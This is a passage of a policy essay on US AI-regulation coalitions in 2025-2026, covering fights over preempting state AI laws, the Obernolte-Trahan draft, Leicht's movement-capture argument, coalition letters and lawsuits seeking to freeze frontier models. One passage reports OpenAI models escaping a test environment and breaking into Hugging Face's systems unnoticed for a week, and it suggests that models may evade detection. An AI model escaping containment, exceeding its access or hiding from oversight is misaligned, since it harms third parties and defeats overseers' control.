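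The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn said the new wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked state AI laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes her speech on 1 July, in which she said Congress had failed to pass such laws and the states had succeeded. Cruz blamed "outside interests", including a teachers' union leader.

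EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) records that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium at about 4.30 that morning. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. By then Cruz was urging colleagues to take the clause out, and he had claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Cruz was not neutral, but Blackburn's change of mind did turn a possible win for the moratorium into a heavy defeat. The lesson for the coalitions was that exempting a group's laws wins that group's support only if it trusts the wording.

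### Preemption by order, and a larger tent

An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in response that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

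He is probably right about the law, but states can retreat without losing in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law lacked many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. Two months later, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation.

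On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that proposed overriding state laws on how companies develop AI and stopping states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their product. States could keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and local authorities would still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

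The White House framework also addressed several public worries, including children's safety and the cost of electricity. Neil Chilson, a Republican former technology official, called it "an attempt to build a larger tent" in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Supporters of light regulation can widen their remit too. The White House's promise to protect children gave family groups and cautious Republicans a reason to accept preemption. None of the principles that AP lists concerns catastrophic risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, objected that the framework used children, communities and creators as cover for a lack of accountability.

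Blackburn put forward her own draft the same month. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, it would override state laws only where they conflict with the federal one. The draft also includes the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill against unauthorised copies of people's voices and faces. She had refused a deal that relied on exemptions, and was now asking for federal protections in the same text as preemption.

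### An offer to the safety groups

Preemption creates an awkward choice for a coalition that covers both catastrophic risk and present harms. If Congress offered strict federal rules for the largest models in exchange for canceling every state AI law, a group that cares only about catastrophe might gain a lot, because the federal rules would cover the whole country. Its partners would lose state laws on chatbots for children or on software that fires workers, and get nothing in return. The two sides could avoid this conflict if Congress overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, but the safety groups would then be trading the laws they won in California and New York for the federal rules.

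On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was much closer to the narrow kind of preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

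In exchange, the draft offered much of what the safety groups had lost in the states. Large developers would have to undergo independent audits twice a year, covering loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The federal office in charge would get $100 million a year, up from about $15 million. But the audits and transparency rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also used California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, much longer than New York's 72 hours.

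On catastrophic risk alone, this looks like a good but temporary offer. At least two safety groups publicly rejected it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Before the draft came out, his group had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. The group also works on present harms, so his refusal is not surprising.

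Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he also told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. So he judged the draft partly by what other groups might lose.

Labour and consumer groups were harsher on the draft. The AFL-CIO's position was a "hard no". Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president who had helped write the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' leader, called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry". Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that it did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes or harm to young people. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that two technology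 trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it.

The AFL-CIO feared losing state protections against firing by algorithm, wage manipulation and AI surveillance. As written, the draft would have left most of these protections in place, because they concern how employers use AI and because it exempted labour law. The unions' concern was still reasonable, because the line between development and use is unclear. Texas, for example, forbids anyone to develop AI that encourages people to kill themselves. That is a child-safety rule in effect, but a company's lawyers could call it a rule about development. A court would have to decide, and the company would probably have more lawyers than the other side.

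### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors then narrowed their offer. They split most of the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would expressly keep state protections for minors, laws that apply to everyone, and rules for businesses that use AI. A child-safety group would therefore have much less reason to object than in June.

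SB 53 already contains a small version of this bargain. An amendment to the bill barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Unions, parents' groups and safety groups all supported the bill, though they had only days to react to the amendment, and the ban doesn't seem to have hurt any of them. Few cities want to make such rules, so a ban on local rules is easier to accept than a ban on state rules would be. New York and Illinois have laws they want to keep, and other states are preparing their own.

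Some politicians are comfortable with that division of labour. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Yet he has his own bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he opposes a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

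The safety groups and the companies also have some basis for an agreement. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports his view that this part of the debate could move quickly. A deal limited to those three subjects would not address Public Citizen's complaints, and it would make Congress, which has limited interest in AI legislation, less willing to pass more.

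The Democrats' victory in the midterms improved the terms. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced the freeze with "floor preemption", in which federal rules would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. This would meet Carson's main objection and largely spare safety groups from choosing between federal and state rules. It would also give companies less of what they want from preemption. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told the December panel that the aim should be one consistent standard in all 50 states, but a floor would still let each state set stricter rules.

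Courts or regulators would also have to decide which laws are stronger. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than 15 days, but its law doesn't require audits, so the law as a whole might count as weaker than a federal one that does. New York could keep its deadline and gain the audits if they compared the laws clause by clause, but it could lose the deadline if they compared whole laws.

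## Does a wider agenda push catastrophic risk aside?

Bargaining over preemption gave safety groups reason to worry about their allies. Suppose a coalition asks Congress for audits of the largest AI models, rules on children's chatbots and protection for workers, but a friendly legislator can get only two of the three passed. The legislator might drop the audits, because few voters would notice. A safety group that had campaigned for the whole package would then have spent a year helping to pass two laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

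Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, the commentator Anton Leicht predicted in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates who built a popular movement would lose control of it.

### How a movement could drift

Leicht argues that warnings about loss of control have had plenty of publicity without becoming a political platform, so a mass movement would have to recruit people through their existing worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. These members would commit to a few specific demands and judge the movement by whether it won them. If the leaders later changed those demands, many members would feel betrayed.

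Leicht thinks AI safety is badly suited to this. The policies that would reduce the risk keep changing as the technology does, and nobody can see the risk going down. When leaders struggle to tell members what to ask for, people with simpler causes offer their own demands. He calls it movement capture when newer members with other priorities take over the campaign's direction. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that meet a general wish for AI regulation but do not address catastrophic risk.

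His argument is about mass movements, and it applies less to an organisation such as ControlAI that relies on paid staff.

### Do the demands keep changing?

Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute. He says a movement built around either would now be defending an unworkable policy. He is clearly right about the pause, because AI labs passed GPT-4's level long ago. He also lists other facts that can change which policies are useful, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to run models rather than train them.

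Some parts of AI safety policy changed little between 2024 and 2026. SB 1047 in 2024 and New York's amended law in 2026 used the same computing threshold, and safety groups wanted compulsory outside audits in both years. Legislators may have copied the threshold from one another, so its reuse doesn't prove that it is still a good one. But this continuity suggests that a movement could have kept the same broad demands throughout and left the numbers to specialists.

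Leicht also compares AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one ambitious goal. He thought AI safety had only modest goals, such as transparency, that could never win mass support. But PauseAI already had an ambitious goal, and within weeks the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The comparison is more useful as a warning about what happens after a coalition wins. Leicht points out that the Leave coalition did not hold together on other issues after the referendum, as UKIP's weak results showed. A movement for a pause might also break up once governments agreed to one and had to negotiate the terms.

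### Can anyone see the risk fall?

Leicht says AI safety has no number comparable to the death count in road safety. Once seat belts have prevented as many deaths as they can, road-safety campaigners can point to the remaining deaths and move on to speed limits without anyone accusing them of changing the subject. Some apparent victories in AI safety could even make things worse. For example, a company that stops releasing its most powerful models may keep using them internally, where outsiders know less about them.

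Since he wrote, there have been incidents that campaigners can count. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to the White House reported by MeriTalk, a coalition wrote, "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot." More incidents followed, and a campaign could in principle track whether the number falls each year.

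The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure, because a rise might mean only that companies had started looking harder, and a fall might mean that models had become better at avoiding detection. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its model had done to Hugging Face, according to a letter from ten House members described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. So Leicht is mostly right on this point, but the incidents did give campaigners a way to explain the danger to people who had never thought about it.

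### Do easier causes take over?

The mixed motives of PauseAI Australia's recruits and the London marcher's complaints about the speeches are signs of the pressure Leicht describes. The Pro-Human AI Coalition also left the prohibition on superintelligence out of its stated aims.

It is hard to find a safety group that widened its agenda and then gave up on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute kept its prohibition in the Declaration, Encode still campaigns on the largest models, and Stop Killer Robots still treats its treaty as the main objective after 14 years. This evidence is weak, because most AI coalitions have had a wide agenda for only a year or two. Staff may also spend less time on catastrophic risk without any change in their group's public statements.

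The evidence is better for Leicht's last step, in which politicians respond to public worry with measures that don't address catastrophe. The White House's March 2026 framework, with its promises on children and electricity prices, seems to be one example. In California, neither of the AI bills discussed in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* has the emergency shutdown requirement that Newsom vetoed with SB 1047. But politicians might have done the same if safety groups had never mentioned children, because parents and unions were already asking for laws of their own.

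Leicht instead proposes a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for people it can credibly claim to represent. He praises Encode for matching its identity as a youth organisation with work on legislation about child sexual abuse material. Workers' and artists' groups could do the same on their own issues and lend support in particular policy fights. A new faction would also have less to capture, because each group is narrow.

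This is closer to what his opponents want than it sounds, because he accepts that safety advocates need allies with other concerns. But he objects to combining all those concerns in one movement that people identify with AI safety.

### The reply that extinction is last already

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the "anti-politics" of the AI safety field. McCoy expects Congress to pass AI laws one way or another, and thinks the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in them. If the field stays away to protect its message, he expects that "its concerns will be left out".

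The polls give this reply some support. If extinction already comes last among people's worries about AI, a wider agenda can hardly push it lower. McCoy also argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so they need allies whose members vote. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post from August 2026, makes the related complaint that the side that has turned up organised at every stage of AI legislation is not the public.

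Leicht partly concedes the problem. He told Transformer that there is a huge knowledge gap between AI insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution.

However, legislators may not rank a cause last just because the public does. SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature when few voters had heard of it. A low profile can even help, because a legislator can support a technical safety rule without starting a partisan fight. Supporting such a rule becomes much harder once an industry is willing to spend heavily against its sponsors to deter others, and McCoy's argument is most persuasive in that situation.

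McCoy's reply is also mainly about getting onto the agenda, whereas Leicht is worried about what happens when someone later cuts provisions from the bill. Suppose ten groups have one clause each and a legislator can keep only six. If the groups decide by majority, the safety clause depends on at least five partners valuing it above something their own members asked for. The clause is more likely to survive if the safety group can withdraw its support and take useful votes or expertise with it. McCoy's argument therefore works best for safety groups that contribute something their partners would miss.

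### What experiments have tested

The most relevant experiments address the reverse of Leicht's question, whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the 2023 pause letter feared. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a cause of immediate harm or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

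So concern about one AI danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another. This is also a reason to doubt Leicht's fear, but only a mild one, because extinction starts from a weaker position and might be easier to crowd out. A direct test would compare people who read about extinction alone with people who read about extinction, jobs and children together.

Headline experiments also cannot measure what happens inside organisations. A reader can worry about two issues at once, but a lobbyist with twenty minutes in a senator's office has to choose between them, as does a director with money to hire one more person.

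*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses the distraction argument by reasoning rather than experiment. The argument, as the paper reconstructs it, is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing now by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about future systems.

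Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise, to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. As for the executives, they were prominent among the people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but many academics and others without their financial interests signed it too. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.)

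Politicians in the United States paid more attention to catastrophic risk in 2026 than in 2024, although coalitions had widened their agendas in between. The effect Leicht predicted seems not to have appeared, but the year's incidents probably account for much of the increase and could be hiding some displacement. With fewer other causes competing for their time, politicians might have done still more about catastrophic risk.

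### Bigger packages and more varied supporters

Research outside AI gives some idea of whether wide alliances succeed. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked Americans to choose between policy packages whose contents varied at random. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee to climate policy increased support for the package.

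The survey evidence favours a wide agenda if the aim is public approval. It doesn't show that the climate measures would survive in Congress, because respondents choose between complete packages, while legislators can take them apart. The American left also had well-known economic policies to attach to climate policy. A package combining AI model audits with data centre rules would have less certain appeal, since many unions support building data centres.

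Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) studied a different kind of breadth in *Prioritized Interests*, the variety of interests supporting a bill. Using data on which organisations supported several thousand bills in Congress, he found that committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from a wide range of industries and causes. He did not find the same association for the number of supporters or their campaign contributions. Committee chairs may treat varied support as a sign that a bill can pass. But the result is a correlation, and bills that are easy to pass may attract more varied supporters. Many bills that committees take up also never become law.

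The two studies support different strategies, because Bergquist and colleagues tested adding policies to a package, while Lorenz counted the different kinds of groups behind one bill. A safety coalition can recruit more kinds of groups without adding a clause to its bill, as happened when the Iron Workers and the National Organization for Women endorsed SB 1047. This should be much less likely to push catastrophic risk aside, because the coalition has fewer demands to trade against one another.

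### What coalitions asked for in 2026

Coalition letters are a reasonable place to check whether other issues displace catastrophic risk, because each letter has room for only a few demands. Five letters from 2026 cover a useful range.

In May, Humans First organised a letter to President Trump from more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon. The signatories wanted the government to test and approve dangerous models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). In June, more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the Obernolte-Trahan bill (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026).

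On 9 September, 28 groups from left and right asked the White House to publish its confidential framework for reviewing advanced models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A week later, 20 groups wrote to the Senate about what any federal AI law should contain, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also published. Two days after the midterms, more than 50 groups told Democratic leaders what to require of committee chairs. Bolden sets out the conditions in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

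| Letter | Main demands | Is catastrophic risk a stated reason? | Would the demands reduce it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First, May | Compulsory testing and government approval before release | Yes, including bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure | Yes, for released models | Axios |
| 130+ groups, June | Reject the preemption bill | Not in the announcement, which stresses children, deepfakes, health, jobs and the military | Unclear; it would protect state laws but lose federal audits | Demand Progress |
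| Left-right letter, 9 September | Publish the White House framework | No | Only indirectly | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Letter to the Senate, 16 September | Binding government standards; compulsory independent audits; freedom for states to go further | Yes, including "plausibly existential" risk | Yes | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| 50+ groups, November | Chairs who back binding rules, protect state laws and refuse industry election money | Only as "advanced AI risks" | Partly, depending on the rules | Bolden |

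The letter to the Senate fits Leicht's argument least well. Its signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children, as well as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They called their demands on advanced AI the minimum they would expect from a federal law. Extra safety rules for children's chatbots came near the end, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", so this coalition gave a present harm lower priority than advanced AI.

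The left-right letter gives his view more support. Besides leaving out catastrophe, it presents the government's power to restrict access to a model as a concern, whereas many safety campaigners want governments to have that power. It also expresses hope that the United States will "maintain its lead over China in the AI race", wording PauseAI would not use. Such wording presumably made it easier for free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity to sign. Giovanni Rocco, announcing the letter for Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentioned cybersecurity, the workforce, children's wellbeing and national security. Publication would still help safety groups, who can't judge whether the reviews test for loss of control until they know what the reviews involve.

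Eight groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed both September letters (counting Demand Progress and its political arm as one group). Within a week, they had joined one coalition that didn't mention catastrophic risk and another that put it first, so neither letter alone would be a good guide to their priorities.

The June letter involved a more serious conflict. A coalition whose public case was about children, deepfakes and jobs wanted Congress to reject the bill, which would have required audits covering loss of control. At least two safety groups also opposed the bill, so the wider coalition didn't obviously deprive the safety groups of something they wanted. Someone who cares only about catastrophe might still say the letter pushed catastrophic risk aside.

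Humans First's demand has a gap unrelated to its allies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the group's letter asked for safety testing before models ship. A company could avoid that testing by keeping its most dangerous model for its own staff, so winning the demand would be the kind of false victory Leicht warned about. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute signed the letter despite this gap.

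### Rewarding politicians for the wrong thing

Leicht's mismatch looks most plausible in election campaigns. A movement influences politicians by making them expect a reward for doing what it wants, and he argues that a vague message lets them earn that reward by doing something easier.

In October 2026, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, the similarly named Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in spending against three candidates, all backed by Leading the Future (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

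A politician watching those races might well conclude that industry money had become a liability. That helps safety groups, but it doesn't necessarily lead politicians to support audits. A candidate could refuse Leading the Future's help and denounce AI billionaires without ever voting for a rule on dangerous models. The groups behind the November letter therefore made backing binding rules a separate condition of their support, so refusing the money would not be enough.

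Safety groups also endorse other organizations' causes. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed a statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside the Communications Workers of America and the National Domestic Workers Alliance. Signing a statement takes little time, so this is hardly evidence that the two groups are drifting away from catastrophic risk. It would be more worrying if they had moved staff from that work to the campaign.

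### When an ally asks for a halt

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Only one of the four, the Alliance for Secure AI, is mainly an AI safety group. The others are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on technology's harm to children.

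The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that the chance of a disastrous outcome was 25 per cent.

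A judge may well refuse to halt a whole industry on these grounds. But the plaintiffs want more than the audits and standards in the September letter to the Senate. A consumer organisation and a children's group are asking for something close to PauseAI's demand.

Public Citizen took up extinction risk after working on other harms from AI. In May 2024, its executive vice president called AI "an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy" in the group's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, but "existential" did not refer to extinction. In autumn 2025 Public Citizen was working on deepfake video, chatbots for children, biased answers from Grok and the use of AI to decide health coverage. It signed the June letter against preemption, and five months later it was in court over what the complaint calls products "that could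 kill us all".

The plaintiffs told the court that the companies' models had forced them to divert resources from projects they had already planned, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. They have a legal reason to say so, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. Still, Leicht predicted that allies' causes would take resources from safety, whereas these allies say that catastrophic risk pushed their other work aside.

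Belonging to the same coalitions as safety groups may have helped change Public Citizen's position, but AI cybersecurity incidents explain the change at least as well. After the attack on Hugging Face, Public Citizen's director of federal AI governance argued in the group's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that voluntary industry efforts could not replace government action. The ten House members who warned of "true catastrophes" in September also cited the incidents, without needing a coalition of unions and parents to point them out.

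Some state lawsuits combine present harms and catastrophic risk without any formal coalition. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, they want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The states sued over present harms, but the remedies they seek cover much more than chatbots.

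The November plaintiffs might still disagree about when to lift a freeze or drop the case. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund and wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". Someone worried only about catastrophe could support lifting the freeze once the first condition was met. Brooke Istook, the Heat Initiative's chief executive, began by citing children whom chatbots had pushed towards suicide. If the companies offered strong protections for children in return for dropping the case, her organisation would have more reason to consider the offer than the Alliance for Secure AI would.

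## What does widening do to a coalition's credibility?

Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative also make the November lawsuit harder to discredit. An AI company can call the Alliance for Secure AI a group of doomsayers, but that charge is less convincing against Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that was working on deepfakes and health coverage before it took up extinction risk.

Such partners can help a coalition with one audience and hurt it with another. Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate where money or effort will do the most good. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Akshyae Singh, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, says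 the usual response everywhere else is "Who are you guys?" Similarly, a union's endorsement might reassure a Democratic legislator but convince a Republican official that the whole campaign is left-wing.

### Paid organisers and real concern

Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 because senators believed the public opposition was real. If safety funders had spent the previous year organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to those funders and called the opposition astroturfing, a funded campaign presented as spontaneous public feeling.

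Leicht argues that a politician doesn't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists. The activists matter as a sign that many other voters feel the same way, and they become less convincing once the politician learns that somebody recruited them. The suspicion could then spread to people nobody recruited. Leicht wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching safety funders and dismissing advice they could link to those funders.

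He probably overstates how much public feeling influenced the vote, since governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers. But something close to what he feared happened six months after he wrote.

In March 2026 The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety groups, described Humans First as a fake grassroots organisation that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right. Trump's adviser David Sacks shared the story and called the group "a censorship power play", in a post that had more than 21 million views by the newsletter's count. Humans First's co-founder Joe Allen did come from the populist right, but some of the facts are awkward for the group. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a partisan article that relays reports by Fox News and NBC News, notes that incorporation records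 list staff of the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees. The Center also lent the group money to start.

About a month later Humans First gave up bipartisan organising, made the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer its chair and announced that its progressive staff would set up their own organisation. The Dossier treated this as a confession, though it could also have been an honest way to tell conservatives whom they were dealing with. The separation was incomplete, as the group's website in July listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as the organiser of one of its protests. Fox News reported that footage of five protests showed few people. The small crowds may have hurt the group's credibility more than the loan did, because a large crowd is the most convincing reply to a charge of astroturfing.

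The exposure doesn't seem to have put off Humans First's allies. The Decoder lists Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories of the group's letter to Trump that May. Humans First had lost any chance of persuading Sacks but kept the people who already agreed with it. How undecided legislators reacted is unknown.

Widening can make a coalition look as if it has a hidden motive. The Dossier also accused the same donors of using child safety as a "Trojan horse" for regulation in Republican states. John Sherman's remark about taking "side roads" makes that charge easier to believe, as does Tegmark's hope that legislators would later extend child-safety tests to wider risks. But both men explained their strategy to journalists, so they were not hiding it.

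Anonymous donors make it harder for a coalition to claim it is transparent. Public First Action, part of the network that supports candidates who want to regulate AI, lists transparency among its top policy issues. Yet it had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to political funds, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. On the industry's side, Innovation Council Action, which promotes Trump's AI agenda, doesn't have to name its donors either, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future, went further. A marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's warnings about Chinese AI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

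### Effective altruism as a target

Conservative attacks on the safety groups' donors and connections had started earlier. In September 2025 a former Defense Department official accused Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, of deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and contractor jobs. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* also reports RAND's reply that Matheny wants a wide range of views and that existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI.

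A year later, government officials joined in and cast effective altruists as the enemy, Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A memo then circulated in the White House, accusing the movement of putting "shrimp over families" (some effective altruists work on animal welfare) and of building an "AI-doom pipeline". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls this a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, attribute it to a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there.

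Effective altruism is an easy target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32. Some of the people under attack distanced themselves from the movement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had already said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, defended the movement's record, telling AFP that global health had received much more of its money than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the founders, also defended it in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, citing an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations to the organisations it recommends will save more than 340,000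 lives.

Those are good answers to the charge that the movement is a cult, but they don't answer the narrower and largely true complaint that one group of donors pays for much of the campaign for AI regulation. Critics haven't shown that the money explains the opinions. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, tries to show this in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article about an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Encode and a nonprofit called Guidelight helped organise the letter, and the newspaper traces their funders, their leaders' previous jobs and even one leader's account on an effective altruism forum. These links establish that the organisers know one another, but they give no reason to think that 1,300 people signed something they didn't believe,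 at some risk to their careers.

The attacks did not obviously persuade the public either. Forlini observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Alarming news also came from the laboratories that month, so concern might have grown more without the attacks.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit against Elon Musk and suggested that he had some connection with its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon of OpenAI defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that the company wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

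Encode's Nathan Calvin previously worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #15*, he says a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53. He denied that Musk was involved with Encode. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, he complains that OpenAI can't believe Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this".

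A company in a lawsuit with a rival has some reason to ask who funds the rival's supporters. It has much less reason to ask for messages about a state bill, so OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53 suggests that it was at least partly interested in its critics' lobbying. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill.

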